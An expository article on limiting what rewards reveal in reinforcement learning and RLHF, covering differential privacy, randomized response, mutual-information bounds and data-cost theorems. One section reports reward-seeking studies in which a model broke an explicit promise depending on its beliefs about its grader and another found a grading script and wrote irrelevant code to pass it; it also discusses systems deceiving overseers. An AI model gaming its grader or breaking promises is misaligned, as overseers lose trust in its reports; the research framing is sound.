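# Limiting what a reward reveals: noise, quantization and differential privacy in reinforcement learning

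## What a reward gives away and the ways to limit it

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) in return, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. In a survey of security and privacy in the field, Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that has to find a target on a grid of squares by moving up, down, left or right. In one square there are obstacles on three sides, so those three moves earn less than a step down, which brings the robot nearer the target. After enough attempts, the policy for that square is to move down.

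A trained policy reveals something about the rewards its designers chose. For example, someone who watches a robot move across a grid from several starting squares can work out where the target is and which squares the owner wants it to avoid. Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms do this systematically, by taking a policy or a record of behaviour and searching for a reward function that would explain it. Engineers can limit such inferences by adding noise to the rewards, making the rewards coarser, or training under differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any one record can influence the result.

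With language models, the action is a response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. They normally fit the reward model using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can do without the human judges. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) typically gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. *REAL*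 (2026), a paper on language models as judges, describes this as the common form.

RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy drifts away from a fixed reference policy, generally the model as it stood before this stage. Training on the score alone can exploit the reward model's errors, degrade the text or collapse it onto a few outputs, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains. Write x for the prompt, y for the response, π for the policy, π₀ for the reference policy and β for the weight of the penalty. Training then maximizes the average of r(x, y) minus β·KL(π ‖ π₀), and the exact solution is

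π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns this formula around. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

so the trainer can skip the reward model and fit the policy straight to the comparisons.

If training has reached the optimum, anyone who has both π and π₀ and knows β can use the second formula to compute the difference in reward between any two responses to a prompt, because Z(x) cancels. The robot's best route reveals less about its rewards. It stays the same if every reward on the grid is multiplied by ten, so the route alone isn't enough to determine the reward values.

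### Who could learn what

An outsider may have a copy of the policy or only observe its behaviour. Lei and colleagues use the standard terms white-box for an attacker who can see the parameters, structure and training method, black-box for one who can see only inputs and outputs, and grey-box for anything in between. If a model's weights can be downloaded, everyone has close to white-box access.

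The trained system can also use what a reward reveals. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and lets beliefs about what that grader rewards guide its behaviour. They used synthetic documents, not rewards, to give a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 opposite beliefs about its grader. It broke an explicit promise 87% of the time under one belief and 9% under the other. In another case, a model found a grading script in its working environment and wrote irrelevant code to satisfy it. Limiting what the reward conveys would not stop a model from learning about its grader in either of these ways.

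The information at risk also comes on two scales, the smaller of which is a single person's judgement. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, point out that a choice between two answers to a politically charged prompt may expose the annotator's stance, beliefs or group membership, which could lead to harassment or employment discrimination. They treat the prompt and the responses as public, since these often come from public posts or from a model. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, think this protects too little when the feedback comes from ordinary users. In their example, a user asks about a change of medication, and the prompt reveals more than the preference does because it describes the user as a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with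 early-onset Parkinson's disease.

The larger secret is the designer's objective, the overall rule or preference that the rewards express. In *Rethinking Privacy in RL for Sequential Decision-making in the Age of LLMs*, Fan, Wattenhofer and colleagues (2025) observe that in healthcare or a competitive market, the owner may want to hide the strategy itself. They argue that protecting separate samples cannot bound how much the whole policy reveals.

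Most of the technical literature is about protecting the people who supply feedback. A different motive, from AI safety, is to keep a powerful system from learning about the humans who made it. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes "STEM AI", a plan to train a system only on scientific, technical and mathematical problems and use transparency tools to check that it reasons about nothing else. Hubinger argues that the system would be far less able to trick people if it lacked complex models of human behaviour. Hubinger refers readers to Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's essay "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019) for the longer case.

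Hubinger acknowledges that such a system could not help align later systems, because its safety depends on not thinking about humans at all. Its narrowness might also make it uncompetitive, and it might build further models that do consider the outside world. Human oversight is difficult too, since a system that learns from its overseers' verdicts is likely to learn about the overseers.

STEM AI limits what a system learns about people by restricting its subject matter. Noisy or coarse rewards would serve the same aim, but to a much smaller extent. They can cap how much information the rewards add, but a language model's pretraining text already contains a great deal about people. The cap also can't be total, because the rewards exist to convey the designer's objective, and a system that learned nothing about that objective would not have learned the task. This conflict doesn't arise when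 the goal is only to hide one annotator's answer.

### Differential privacy

In *Differential Privacy*, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) use a payroll example to show why privacy needs randomness. A company with 25 employees announces that their average salary is $500,000. It then hires Rick and announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone who knows the headcount can calculate that Rick earns $630,000. If the company had added noise to both averages, nobody could tell whether the rise came from Rick's salary or from the noise.

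The formal definition starts from neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The bound holds in both directions because D and D′ are interchangeable. ε is the privacy budget. With δ = 0, no output can be more than about 1.11 times as likely under one dataset as under its neighbour when ε = 0.1, or about 148 times as likely when ε = 5. If ε is also 0, the output does not depend on the data, so privacy is perfect but the output is useless. δ allows for rare failures, and practitioners usually set it well below one divided by the number of records.

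What differential privacy protects depends on what counts as a record. Neighbouring datasets differ by one record, which may be added, removed or exchanged for another. Label differential privacy (label DP) compares datasets that have identical prompts and responses but differ in one preference label. Cho and Sun's definition of neighbours lets the prompt, both responses and the label change together.

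The definition of differential privacy implies the post-processing rule, which says that no computation on the output can weaken the guarantee unless it has further access to the data. This holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the algorithm. The guarantee therefore also holds against the trained system, however capable it is, because anything the system computes from its own weights is a computation on the output.

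Repeated use of the data weakens the guarantee. Under the composition rule, two releases with budgets ε₁ and ε₂ have a joint budget of ε₁ + ε₂, which matters when training passes over the same comparisons several times and draws fresh noise on each pass. Under the corresponding rule for groups of records, called group privacy, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records together. An annotator who supplies 50 comparisons, each protected at ε = 0.1, therefore has a combined guarantee of 5. If a different objective on the designer's part would have flipped 10,000 labels, the combined figure is 1,000. The probability of a given output could then differ between the two objectives by a factor of up to e^1000, so the guarantee puts no practical limit on what the output reveals about the objective.

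Differential privacy leaves this gap on purpose. Fioretto and colleagues imagine Rick, a smoker in the early 1950s who takes part in a study linking smoking to lung cancer. His insurer learns of the result and raises his premium. The study hurts Rick, but it would have reached the same conclusion without him, so by this standard it does not violate his privacy. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) likewise concern the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. The designer's objective in a set of human comparisons resembles the link between smoking and cancer, because it is a pattern across the records as a whole and training must find it to be useful.

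Randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed for surveys in 1965, obscures each person's answer but still lets an analyst estimate the total. The respondent to a sensitive yes-or-no question flips a coin in private, tells the truth on tails, and lets a second flip decide the answer on heads. A person with the trait says yes with probability 3/4 and a person without it with probability 1/4, so a single yes is weak evidence of the trait. If 300 of 1,000 people have the trait, the expected number of yes answers is 225 + 175 = 400, and an analyst can work backwards from the observed count to estimate the 300.

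Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, apply the general form to preference labels. It keeps the true label with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and flips it otherwise. The two probabilities stand in the ratio e^ε, exactly what the definition allows with δ = 0. A budget of 0.1 keeps 52.5% of labels, a budget of 1 keeps 73%, and a budget of 3 keeps 95%. Warner's coins correspond to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) uses the same rule in a setting where labels arrive round by round.

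### Where a limit can enter

Information passes from the reward source (the people, program or reward model behind the rewards, and their aims) through several steps before it reaches anyone who watches the policy act. If one of these steps is differentially private, its guarantee also covers whatever later steps compute from its output, by the post-processing rule. The guarantee does not cover the raw data before that step, or a later step that uses the raw data again.

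1. The label. In the local form of label DP, each annotator's choice goes through randomized response before the learner sees it, so nobody downstream ever holds the true answer. In the central form a trusted party keeps the true labels and adds noise to the result, generally less noise for the same ε. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) compares two ways of randomizing a label that summarizes many people's answers. Randomized response treats all wrong labels alike, so on a rating scale a near miss is no likelier than the opposite extreme. The exponential mechanism instead draws the label at random, with better odds for answers that more people gave.

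2. The reward model. Cho and Sun make only this stage private and derive the policy from it by post-processing, for instance by sampling several responses from the reference policy and returning the one with the highest score. The policy never touches the comparisons, so the whole budget can go into the reward model. They also have a technical reason. Private training has to bound each record's influence, and the gradient of a policy has no natural bound, because it contains a division by probabilities that can be close to zero. A reward model that trains only a final linear layer on features of bounded size has a bounded gradient from the start.

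3. The reward function, noised once. If the rewards form a table, such as one number for each square of the robot's grid, the designer can add noise to every entry before training and then discard the original. The standard choice is Laplace noise, with a scale equal to the largest change one record can cause divided by ε. For entries between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, so the typical noise is larger than the whole range of rewards. Training can then consult the noisy table any number of times without further loss of privacy.

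4. The reward at each step. Here fresh noise enters whenever the system receives a reward. Averaging over many visits to the same square removes most of it, and the composition rule registers this as a budget that grows with every visit. Clipping and quantization (rounding to a few allowed levels) can act here or on the table as a whole. Neither involves chance, so neither gives differential privacy on its own: two rewards that round to the same level become indistinguishable, while two that round to different levels remain perfectly distinct.

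5. The gradient. DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, computes the gradient for each record separately, shrinks any that exceeds a set length, adds random noise to the total and only then updates the model. The noise spreads over every parameter being trained, which in a language model can mean billions. Jiang and colleagues found that reversing a preference label in DPO moves the gradient along a single direction, which the text of the prompt and responses fixes completely. Their method randomizes only that direction, by rescaling each example's loss at random.

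6. The sampling of actions. A policy that sometimes takes a second-best action is harder to read than one that always takes the best. The exponential mechanism chooses options with a probability that rises exponentially with their score, and the KL-penalized policy above has the same shape, with the reward as the score. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) argues, as its title indicates, that the penalty can supply a privacy guarantee by itself. Randomness at this late point can obscure the reward from someone who sees only the actions. Someone with access to the weights can compute the action probabilities directly, and the system that does the sampling has them already.

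## What noise, coarse rewards and privacy guarantees bound, in bits

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about X before anyone sees Y, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H is Shannon entropy. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) describes it as the average number of questions of the form "does x belong to set S?" that the best questioner needs to find x. An objective that is equally likely to be any of 1,024 candidates has an entropy of 10 bits. If training reveals 4 bits about it, the average remaining uncertainty is 6 bits, the same as for 64 equally likely candidates. Privacy theorems usually use natural logarithms, so their units are nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

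### Why one bound covers every observer

*Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) lists the data-processing inequality among its basic tools. The inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Let X be the designer's objective, Y the training log (every action, observation and reward) and Z the trained policy. The policy then can't contain more information about the objective than the log does. As with the post-processing rule, a cap on what the log reveals also applies to anything an outsider or the trained system itself computes from Z.

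A reinforcement learning system uses earlier rewards to choose what to try next, so the data from each step depends on the steps before it. The chain rule for mutual information accounts for this by adding up what each step reveals given everything before it. *Posterior sampling* is an algorithm that draws a model of the environment from its current posterior distribution and follows the best policy for that model. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the draw adds no information because it is not an observation of the real environment. Information comes only from the resulting episode, and the total over all episodes cannot exceed the initial entropy of the learning target. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the policy returned at the end of training, which adds no information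 because the observations and the algorithm's internal randomness determine it.

The argument fails if information about the objective reaches the policy by another route, such as pretraining text or the choice of training tasks. Training a robot only in kitchens, for example, reveals something about the objective before any reward is given. In these cases the cap applies only to what the rewards add to existing knowledge, so even a small cap can offer little protection. If pretraining has already narrowed the objective to 1,000 equally likely candidates, 10 bits are enough to identify the right one.

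### Counting the rewards

Suppose each reward takes one of L levels and training uses N rewards. There are L^N possible sequences, and a quantity with L^N possible values has an entropy of at most log₂(L^N) bits. Actions add nothing about the objective beyond the rewards that shaped them, and neither do the environment's responses, provided they don't themselves depend on the objective. So

I(objective; policy) ≤ I(objective; training log) ≤ N log₂ L.

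Ten thousand pass/fail rewards can carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. The limit rises to about 23,200 bits with a five-point scale and 80,000 with 256 levels. Rounding from 256 levels to two therefore cuts the limit by a factor of eight, as does keeping 256 levels and using an eighth as many rewards.

The true figure is often much lower than the bound, because a predictable reward conveys little information. If a system already passes 99% of its tests, each result carries at most 0.08 bits on average. The bound also includes information about any subject. For example, when a program checks sums against the correct answers, the rewards follow from arithmetic and reveal almost nothing about the person who ran it.

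Language models trained with RLVR already receive very few bits per attempt. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), pretraining computes a loss on every token, while RLVR computes a single number, often binary, at the end of an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

A deterministic policy for n states with m actions in each is one of m^n possibilities, so it can hold at most n log₂ m bits, regardless of the number of rewards. For a robot with four moves on a 10 × 10 grid, the limit is 200 bits. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that, for any non-constant reward function, an optimal deterministic policy contains n log m bits of information about its environment. A policy can therefore hold as much information as possible and still reveal little about the designer.

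*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies the counting argument to a designer's objective. In its model, the designer encodes the true reward function r* in a message of k bits, and the agent builds a proxy reward r̂ from the message alone, so k ≥ I(r*; r̂). If the message length can vary with r*, nearly the same bound holds for the average length.

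They argue, however, that under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed objective over outcomes will almost always cause a catastrophe, because a safe objective would take an impractically large number of bits to convey. If those conditions hold, giving a very capable optimizer less information about what its designer wants makes the danger worse. They propose limiting the agent's capabilities.

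### From privacy budgets to bits

Noise reduces the information each reward can carry. A fair binary label that randomized response flips with probability q conveys 1 − h(q) bits, where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). At ε = 1, the flip probability is 0.27 and the label conveys 0.16 bits. It conveys 0.72 bits at ε = 3 and only 0.0018 bits at ε = 0.1.

The noise on each label is independent, so by the chain rule N labels can reveal at most N times these figures, even if the true labels are closely related. Ten thousand labels can therefore reveal at most 18 bits at ε = 0.1 and about 1,600 bits at ε = 1, whether about the designer's objective or anything else.

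The central form of differential privacy puts no separate noise on each label, so this count does not apply there. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, supply the translation for a single record. They require that

I(Xᵢ; Y | all the other records) ≤ ε nats

for every record Xᵢ and every possible distribution of the data, where Y is the output. Pure differential privacy, the kind with δ = 0, implies this condition. It even implies a bound of min{ε, ε²} nats, and for small ε a sharper calculation lowers that bound to about ε²/2. The information condition implies (ε′, δ′)-differential privacy in turn, with parameters that shrink to zero as ε does.

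Conversely, (ε, δ)-differential privacy implies the information condition only if the set of possible records or the set of possible outputs is finite. Preference labels meet this requirement because they have only two values, but real-valued rewards with real-valued noise do not. Even where the two definitions are equivalent, their numerical bounds differ. For instance, an information bound of 0.02 nats only guarantees that changing one record moves the probability of any event by at most 0.2.

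The condition limits what an attacker who already knows every other record can learn. Cuff and Yu show why this assumption matters with a database of n identical binary entries, whose average a curator publishes with a little Laplace noise. Someone who knows the other entries already knows the last one, so the conditional information is zero. Anyone else learns that entry almost perfectly, gaining nearly one bit. Annotators who all follow the same instructions from a designer produce data of this kind.

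For the dataset as a whole, which theorem applies depends on whether the records are independent. The table compares the bounds for n = 10,000 binary labels at ε = 0.1.

| Protection | Condition on the true labels | Bound | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | n bits | 10,000 |
| Pure DP | Any | min{nε, (nε)²} nats (Cuff and Yu) | 1,443 |
| Pure DP | Independent | ε²n/2 nats (Steinke and Zakynthinou) | 72 |
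| (ε, δ)-DP, δ = 10⁻⁶ | Any | No general bound of order εn | 10,000 |
| (ε, δ)-DP, δ = 10⁻⁶ | Independent and fair | About εn/2 nats (Steinke and Zakynthinou) | 721 |
| Randomized response on each label | Any | n(1 − h(q)) bits | 18 |

The bound of nε nats comes from applying group privacy to all n records at once. McGregor, Mironov and colleagues (2010), in *The limits of two-party differential privacy*, established a bound of the same order for two parties who compute on their joint data. De (2011), in *Lower bounds in differential privacy*, uses that result to derive a limit of 3εn for a single database, under a definition that uses 2^ε instead of e^ε. Since n binary labels can carry at most n ln 2 nats, the nε bound is tighter than that limit only when ε is below about 0.69.

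De also proves that nothing similar holds once δ is above zero. The proof takes a very large collection of n-bit databases, any two of which differ in many places, like the codewords of an error-correcting code. A specially designed query turns each database into a long list of numbers, and the lists are so far apart that Gaussian noise almost never moves one closer to another list than to its original position. Anyone who sees the noisy list can therefore tell which database produced it, which reveals almost all n bits. The procedure still satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, with a δ that can be exponentially small in n, because neighbouring databases remain hard to tell apart, but no two databases in the collection are neighbours. De calls the query contrived, and the result shows what the definition allows rather than what ordinary training does.

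Steinke and Zakynthinou's bound for (ε, δ)-differential privacy is consistent with De's result because the two make different assumptions about the records. The bound assumes that each record is one of two known alternatives, chosen by its own fair coin. The output then reveals at most τn nats about n records, where τ is the most that changing one record can move the probability of any event. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, τ is about 0.05. De's result depends on records that are far from independent, since a few entries of a codeword constrain the rest.

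Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, find the same difference between the general case and independent records for a version of the guarantee that suits Gaussian noise, with a parameter ρ in place of ε. The output reveals at most ρn² nats in general and ρn nats if the records are independent. Both bounds apply to De's mechanism because it uses Gaussian noise. At the smallest δ that De allows, ρ is proportional to 1/n, so the general bound grows in proportion to n while the bound for independent records stays constant.

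A designer's objective makes labels dependent, because a different objective would have changed many of them together. Bounds for independent labels are therefore a poor measure of how well the objective is hidden, though they are useful for single judgements. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows that if the labels are independent and fair, pure differential privacy limits the fraction anyone can guess correctly, on average, to e^ε/(1 + e^ε) (73% at ε = 1). Randomized response is the worst case and reaches this limit exactly.

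A smaller bound holds when the learner ignores the order of its records. *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality* (Liu, Shiu and colleagues, 2026) tightens an earlier bound of (|Z| − 1) ln(1 + eεn) nats, where |Z| is the number of different values a record can take. The earlier bound applies when ε ≤ 1 and the records are drawn independently from one distribution. For 10,000 votes on one comparison at ε = 0.1, it gives about 11 bits, since only the count of votes matters. In most preference datasets, however, each label belongs to a particular prompt and pair of responses, so |Z| is huge and the bound is no longer smaller.

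All these figures are averages, which can hide a rare but severe leak. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe an algorithm that usually outputs something fixed but, with probability p, outputs a model that reveals its entire dataset. With 10,000 binary records and p = 0.001, the average leak is about 10 bits, but one run in a thousand reveals all the records. Alvim and colleagues prove more generally that pure differential privacy limits mutual information, but limiting mutual information does not guarantee pure differential privacy. An input that almost never occurs hardly affects the average, even if the output identifies it with certainty.

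### Fresh noise and noise drawn once

Suppose 25 annotators judge the same pair of responses, all of them prefer A, and each label goes through randomized response at ε = 1. Each reported label is right with probability 0.73. The majority of the 25 is right with probability 0.993, because it fails only if at least 13 labels flip. The cap for 25 labels is 4 bits, but the group's preference is at most one bit, and the noisy majority reveals at least 0.94 bits of it. If 15 annotators prefer A and 10 prefer B, the noisy majority is right only about 70% of the time, so randomized response hides a narrow majority much better than a unanimous one.

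The privacy guarantee still holds here. Each annotator still has a privacy budget of 1 and, as in the smoking study, the result would almost certainly have been the same if any one annotator had been left out.

All 25 noisy labels can also come from one person's answer, when training passes over the same comparisons 25 times and applies fresh random flips to the labels on each pass. The majority then matches that person's own label with 99.3% probability, and the composition rule puts the total budget at ε = 25. If the trainer instead applies the random flip once, stores the result and reuses it on every pass, the stored label matches the person's own with 73% probability and ε stays at 1, however many passes there are.

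Rewards in a table behave the same way. In the earlier example, the Laplace noise has scale 2 and one release has ε = 0.5. If the robot receives fresh noise at every visit to a square, the average over 10,000 visits has an error of about 0.03, and the total ε for that entry rises to 5,000. If the noise is drawn only once, the error after 10,000 visits is the same as after the first. Averaging out fresh noise weakens the privacy protection, but it also allows training to succeed with extra data.

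The designer must keep and reuse the noisy value, not the noise. If a designer raises one reward from 0.2 to 0.9 and adds the old noise to the new value, subtracting the old noisy table from the new one gives the change of 0.7 exactly. Cuff and Yu give a similar example, in which one output is a secret number scrambled by a random key and another is the key. Each is harmless alone, but together they reveal the secret. Their rule that the information from separate releases adds up therefore requires either independent noise or releases that are each private even to someone who has seen the earlier ones.

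Noise drawn once also does not hide patterns across entries. Suppose the designer of a table with 10,000 squares gives a reward of 1 to every square in the northern half and 0 to the rest. Each noisy entry is nearly useless alone, but the difference between the two halves' averages has an error of only about 0.06, so the true difference of 1 is easy to detect.

### Why group privacy stops protecting an objective

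Imagine two possible objectives that would have produced opposite labels on k comparisons and the same labels everywhere else. Someone who knows what both would have produced wants to know which one the designer had. By the group privacy rule, pure differential privacy lets the probability of any output differ between the two by a factor of up to e^(kε). For (ε, δ)-differential privacy, Cuff and Yu give the same factor together with a larger allowance for failure,

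δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

An allowance of 1 or more sets no limit, because no probability exceeds 1. The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Its last column gives the chance of identifying the right objective when the two objectives are equally likely beforehand and randomized response is applied once to each label.

| Labels that differ (k) | Largest factor, e^(kε) | Allowance for failure | Chance of naming the right objective |
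|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.000001 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.000016 | 56% |
| 100 | 22,026 | 0.21 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | Above 1 | 94% |
| 10,000 | e^1000 | Above 1 | Over 99.9999% |

The allowance reaches 1 at 116 labels, or at 15 if ε = 1. Bun and Steinke give the general rule that the guarantee becomes vacuous at a group size proportional to log(1/δ)/ε. An objective that shapes thousands of labels far exceeds that size.

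Group privacy gives a worst-case limit, and randomized response leaks less than that limit allows. At k = 100, an observer identifies the right objective only 69% of the time, although the guarantee would allow a probability ratio of 22,026. For 10,000 labels, the form of group privacy that Liu and colleagues use limits the average logarithm of the probability ratio to 1,000 nats. The actual average for randomized response is 50 nats, but a ratio of e^50 is still enough to make the observer effectively certain.

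The 18-bit cap on the same 10,000 labels doesn't provide protection here either. Choosing between two objectives takes one bit, and 18 bits could in principle distinguish about 260,000. The cap limits how much detail the labels can reveal about the objective, but it doesn't stop them from revealing its main features.

A designer could try to restore the guarantee by shrinking ε. To hold the combined budget for 10,000 labels at 1, each label would need ε = 0.0001. Randomized response would then leave 50.0025% of the labels unchanged, and all 10,000 together would carry about 0.00002 bits. Central noise can preserve more information, but any procedure with a combined budget of 1 reveals at most one nat, or 1.44 bits, about the whole set of labels. Guarantees designed for whole objectives therefore start from a different definition of what must be indistinguishable.

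## What the bounds cost in training data: theorems

Noise that hides a single label also makes the label less useful for training, but more labels can make up the difference. Statisticians express this reduction as an effective sample size, which is the number of clean labels that would teach a learner as much as the noisy ones do.

### Effective sample size

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. With 100 honest answers, A's expected lead over an even split is 10 percentage points, or two standard errors, so a learner can usually tell that A is ahead. Randomized response at ε = 1 shrinks the expected lead to 4.6 points, while the answers vary about as much as before, so the learner needs about 470 answers to be equally sure. At ε = 0.1, the lead is half a point and the learner needs about 40,000 answers.

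If randomized response flips each label with probability q, it multiplies every such lead by 1 − 2q, which equals (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). An average becomes twice as precise only with four times as many answers, so n noisy labels are worth

n · ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))²

clean ones.

| Privacy budget ε | Labels left unchanged | Worth of one noisy label, in clean labels | Data needed for the same accuracy |
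|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | 400 times |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 17 times |
| 1 | 73% | 0.21 | 4.7 times |
| 3 | 95% | 0.82 | 1.2 times |

The same factor appears in information theory. KL divergence measures how easily two hypotheses can be told apart from data, and it adds up over independent samples. The data-processing inequality implies only that noise cannot increase it. *Local Differential Privacy Is Equivalent to Contraction of E_γ-Divergence* (Asoodeh, Aliakbarpour and Calmon, 2021) gives this factor as the largest share of the divergence that can remain after randomized response. For two-valued labels, no other local scheme with the same ε can do better, because *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) notes that any such scheme is equivalent to randomized response followed by further processing.

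*Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013) proves a general version for any kind of data. It covers every locally private procedure, including those that choose each person's question based on earlier people's noisy answers. When ε is below 1, n private samples are at most as informative as ε²n non-private ones, up to a constant factor. Randomized response fits this pattern, since its factor is close to ε²/4 when ε is small. The bounds are minimax, meaning they describe the best possible method on the hardest problem in a class, so an easier problem may need less data.

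In many problems with d unknown quantities, the effective sample size falls further, to about ε²n/d. Suppose each person's record consists of 100 numbers. A person who reports all of them must divide one privacy budget 100 ways. Reporting one number, chosen at random, with the whole budget is better, but each number then gets only a hundredth of the reports. At ε = 0.1, data from a million people is about as informative as data from 100 people without privacy, ignoring constants. Label DP avoids this further loss when it protects a preference label, because the label has only one part.

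Local DP also requires more data when the data are unbounded. Duchi and colleagues consider estimating the average of a quantity with a variance of at most 1 but no upper or lower limit. Without privacy, the squared error of the best estimate falls as 1/n. With local DP it falls only as 1/√(ε²n), so reaching a squared error of 0.01 at ε = 0.1 takes on the order of a million samples instead of 100. If the quantity has fixed limits, the rate improves to 1/(ε²n), and on the order of 10,000 samples are enough. A designer can therefore greatly reduce the data needed by fixing the range of the rewards in advance.

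Asoodeh and colleagues also show that under (ε, δ)-local DP, the effective sample size is at most n(1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ)). This bound holds for every ε and δ but is loose when privacy is strong. At ε = 0.1 and negligible δ, it allows an effective sample size of up to 9.5% of n, while randomized response gives 0.25% of n.

Extra data cancel the effect of the noise for anyone who can inspect the result. A designer who adds noise to conceal an objective and then collects enough data to restore the policy's performance therefore gains almost no concealment.

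### Noise and short messages in one framework

Rounding a reward and adding noise to it both restrict what can pass from a record to the learner. *Unified Lower Bounds for Interactive High-Dimensional Estimation Under Information Constraints* (Acharya, Canonne and colleagues, 2020) treats the two as versions of one problem. Each of n people holds an independent sample from an unknown distribution and sends a message to a referee, who estimates the distribution's parameters. Each person sends the message through a permitted channel, which they may choose based on all earlier messages. A communication limit permits any channel whose output has at most ℓ bits, and a privacy limit permits any channel that satisfies local DP, however long its output.

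The proof places possible parameter values at the corners of a k-dimensional cube. Each dimension represents one thing the referee does not know, such as whether a certain average is slightly above or below one half. The theorem bounds how much all the messages together reveal about a typical dimension. The bound depends on the type of limit only through one quantity, which measures how well a single message can be aligned with the k unknowns. Getting a bound for a new type of limit therefore requires working out only that quantity. Acharya and colleagues also give estimation schemes that match their bounds in most of the settings they study.

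A simple scheme shows how the two limits combine. Suppose each of 10,000 people has answered 100 yes-or-no questions but may send only one bit. If each person reports one randomly chosen answer, each question gets about 100 reports. If they also apply randomized response at ε = 1, those 100 reports carry only about as much information as 21 reports without added noise.

Preference labels and pass/fail rewards already fit into one bit, so a one-bit limit doesn't increase the amount of training data needed, though differential privacy still does. A designer can convert a reward between 0 and 1 to one bit by reporting 1 with a probability equal to the reward and 0 otherwise. This keeps the average correct, which is why algorithms for bandit problems (repeated choices among the same few actions) can learn from one-bit rewards.

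These theorems assume that every sample comes from the same distribution. A reinforcement learning system that explores changes the distribution of its own data, so the theorems do not directly apply to it.

### How much information a good policy needs

More data can compensate for noise only if the total information can grow. A designer who caps the total also limits how good the policy can be. Daniel Russo and James Zou proved a bound that makes this limit precise. They originally proved it for the bias that arises when analysts choose what to report after seeing the data.

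Let the objective be random, let I be the mutual information in nats between the objective and the action the policy chooses, and compare the policy with a blind one that takes each action equally often but without regard to the objective. The expected gain over the blind policy satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2I),

where σ measures how widely the reward of any one action varies across the possible objectives. (Formally, it is the reward's sub-Gaussian parameter.) For rewards between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2.

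The proof bounds the expected reward of each action a separately. Conditioning on the policy choosing a shifts the probabilities of the objectives. If the shifted probabilities have KL divergence D from the original ones, the expected reward of a can rise by at most σ√(2D). The average of D over the actions is I, and the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, so the average rise is at most σ√(2I).

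The gain depends on the square root of I, so small improvements need very little information. With rewards between 0 and 1, a gain of 0.1 requires at least 0.03 bits and a gain of 0.5 at least 0.72 bits.

For a specific problem, a direct calculation can give a stronger result. Suppose there are 16 actions, one of them pays, and each is equally likely to be the one. The initial uncertainty is 4 bits, and a blind guess succeeds 6.25% of the time. Now suppose a trained policy picks the right action 90% of the time. Someone who knows the policy's choice still has to find out whether it is right, which takes h(0.1) = 0.47 bits on average. In the 10% of cases where it is wrong, identifying the right action among the other 15 takes up to 3.91 bits, which adds 0.39 bits to the average. The remaining uncertainty is at most 0.86 bits, so the policy must contain at least

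4 − 0.47 − 0.39 ≈ 3.1 bits

about which action pays. This argument is known as Fano's inequality. A policy that is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly contains exactly this amount, so nobody can improve the figure. The simpler version of the inequality that Duchi and colleagues use gives 2.6 bits, and the gain bound with σ = 1/2 gives 2.0.

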